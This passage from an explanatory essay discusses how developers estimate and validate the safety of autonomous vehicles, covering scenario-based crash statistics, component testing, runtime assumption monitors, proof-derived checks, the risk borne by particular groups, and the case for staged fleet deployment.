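The simulations added far less uncertainty than the shortage of road data did. The estimate for approaching a slower vehicle rose visibly at around 37 hours, which De Gelder and Op den Camp attribute to a single recording in which the car was doing about 100 km/h as it approached a vehicle doing about 41 km/h.

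They write that the method could support a claim such as 95% certainty that the fatality rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They give this as an example, not as a result of the case study, and say that a reliable estimate needs much more data than they used.

The calculation leaves out unlisted types of scenario. De Gelder and Op den Camp distinguish whether the assessment includes all relevant types from whether it includes enough variety within each type, and their method addresses only the second question. The three types add up to about 0.20 crashes per hour, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 if the errors are independent. A fourth type that occurred twice an hour and ended in a crash 5% of the time would add another 0.10, but neither the estimate nor its confidence limits would reflect it. For the question of whether all relevant types are included, De Gelder and Op den Camp point to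 Hauer and colleagues' coupon-collector test and to methods for estimating the number of unseen species.

#### Using knowledge of the design

BMW used a related method for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers identify hazard scenarios, measure how often each component fails in them, and simulate the whole system to estimate the remaining risk.

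Testing a car's components individually takes much less data than testing the whole car. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. To show the same failure rate by testing only the whole car, the developers would need about 100,000 successful stops.

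As with the shuttle's camera and radar, a shared weakness would undo this saving. If an unlisted condition made two of the sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, but the 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no example. The simulated risk also excludes any hazard scenario that the developers have not identified. BMW's narrow operating domain presumably makes such omissions less likely.

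Another approach is to require both a scenario test and a crash rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Requiring both is a good way to reject a bad system, but a system that passed could still fail in conditions missing from both the simulator and the track.

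Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods that aim to reduce field testing. For each method, they asked whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what its argument lacks, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. Several methods looked promising, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field tests. One likely reason is that a method usually reduces test distance by assuming something about which conditions matter, and a car on the road meets conditions whether or not they fit that assumption.

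### Monitoring after release

Developers will therefore usually release a vehicle before they have enough field data to settle the question, so they must keep checking afterwards. Poddey and colleagues call this "ongoing validation". Its main tools are assumption monitors, which check design assumptions and should be independent of the designers' model.

A monitor can reveal a condition that nobody has named if it checks a broad assumption. The shuttle's engineers assume that the camera detects every cyclist in front of it. They can monitor this by recording each time the radar detects a moving object that the camera misses. These misses become more frequent when the sun is low, so the engineers can discover that glare is a problem before anyone gets hurt, even though glare was never on their list.

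If no monitor covers a harmful deviation, developers discover it only when it causes an unacceptable loss. The existing models can't explain that loss, so the developers have to do major rework.

**Checks derived from a proof.** Poddey and colleagues rely on a conscientious search for assumptions. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019) that an algorithm should derive them from the system itself. Given a system S and a safety property φ, the algorithm looks for an assumption A about the environment such that

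if A holds, then S satisfies φ.

A must also be efficient to check while the system runs. If A becomes false, the vehicle can switch to a fallback, such as slowing down.

Unlike a list of conditions, this method can cover conditions that nobody listed. If the proof is correct and the shuttle violates φ, then A must have been false. So any condition that leads to a violation, listed or not, must make some part of A false. In the proof that the shuttle never hits the car ahead, one part of A is that the shuttle can brake at 4 m/s² or more. Diesel, wet leaves or an unknown substance would make this part false if it made the road too slippery, and the shuttle could detect that by comparing the braking it requested with the braking it got.

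The method is weaker when A concerns the sensors. The same proof assumes that the shuttle has the correct position of the car ahead. If the sensors miss the car, a check that relies on them will not detect the error. Proofs about learned detectors are also difficult because nobody has precisely defined everything that looks like a cyclist. Seshia presented initial solutions for a simplified version of the problem in planning, so the general method remains a proposal.

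Engineers can also record every event that their model predicts will be very rare, such as emergency braking on an empty road, and track how often such events occur. They don't need to explain an event correctly or wait for an injury to count it. A rising rate is a clear warning, but a falling rate is harder to interpret because the software may be failing to detect the remaining events.

The table shows how these methods would deal with several conditions that the engineers had not listed.

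| Unlisted condition | Assumption monitor | Check derived from a proof | Surprise count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun hides a cyclist from the camera but not the radar | Detects it if it compares the sensors | Detects it if it compares the sensors | Includes the disagreement |
| Diesel on the road | Detects it when the shuttle brakes | Detects it when the shuttle brakes | Includes the weak braking |
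| A costume hides a cyclist from both sensors | Misses it | Misses it | Includes it only if someone reports a near miss |
| A ladder lands just in front of the shuttle | Reacts too late | Reacts too late | Includes it if the shuttle notices the ladder |
| Stopped shuttles delay ambulances | Detects it only if it also tracks blocked roads | Misses it if the proof concerns only collisions | Includes it only if the emergency services report it |

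The costumed cyclist is the hardest case. If no sensor detects her and nobody reports the near misses, the first evidence will be a collision. With a fallen ladder, the engineers can at least study a near miss, even though the warning came too late to prevent it.

### Who bears the risk

Wiesbrock's figures for people on a railway track showed that a low average can hide a high risk for one group. A group can even become worse off when the average improves. Suppose that human drivers in the town would injure 100 pedestrians and cyclists over some period, one of them in a wheelchair, and that driverless shuttles would injure only 20, five of them in wheelchairs. Injuries would fall by 80% overall, but wheelchair users would face five times their previous risk. Poddey and colleagues consider a systematically harmful system intolerable and distinguish its failures from random hardware faults.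 An unlisted condition typically causes systematic harm because every shuttle that meets it has the same weakness.

Defenders of the residual-risk approach can reply that developers should set limits for groups as well as for the total, as Wiesbrock and Warg and colleagues propose. Crash records already allow some of this. Waymo's study separates eleven groups of crash types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. The second comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator, but it can't show whether crashes have become more or less frequent overall. Group limits work for groups that somebody records. If crash reports don't mention wheelchairs, the problem will be hidden in the total. Even with better reports, a small group may have too few crashes for a reliable estimate.

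The acceptable level of risk is also a social choice, and testing cannot determine it. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts. ISO 21448 lists several principles for setting the limit. A new system might have to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, prevent more harm than it causes, or reduce its risk as far as reasonably possible. These principles can give different limits for the same vehicle.

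Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that the human driver is far too low a bar. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, takes the opposite view in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both can be right, since a fleet may be better than today's drivers and still cause injuries that its operator could cheaply prevent. Waymo's reduction in insurance claims depends little on which of two human benchmarks is used. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% for property damage claims and 90% for bodily injury claims.

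Another objection to monitoring is that the public bears the risk while the developers learn. Unlike the shuttle's passengers, who choose to ride in it, the cyclist at the junction never agreed to help find its faults. Developers can answer that new human drivers also learn on public roads, and that if the vehicle is safer than human drivers, more people will die if its deployment is delayed. The second answer is convincing for a fleet with a long record in similar conditions. It is much weaker for a first release, because developers can only get the evidence that would justify exposing the public to the vehicle by doing so.

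In a larger fleet, a fault is likely to injure more people before engineers can repair it. Suppose an unlisted condition causes one injury per 100,000 vehicle-hours, and the engineers need two weeks after the first injury to find and repair the fault. If 100 shuttles run day and night, the first injury comes after about six weeks on average, and 0.3 more can be expected before the repair. With 10,000 shuttles, the averages are about ten hours and 34 more injuries, unless the operator stops the fleet.

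A gradual release, with supervised driving first, low speeds and a readiness to stop every vehicle, addresses much of the objection that a finite list of test conditions cannot be complete. It works less well for a condition that first appears only after the fleet has grown.
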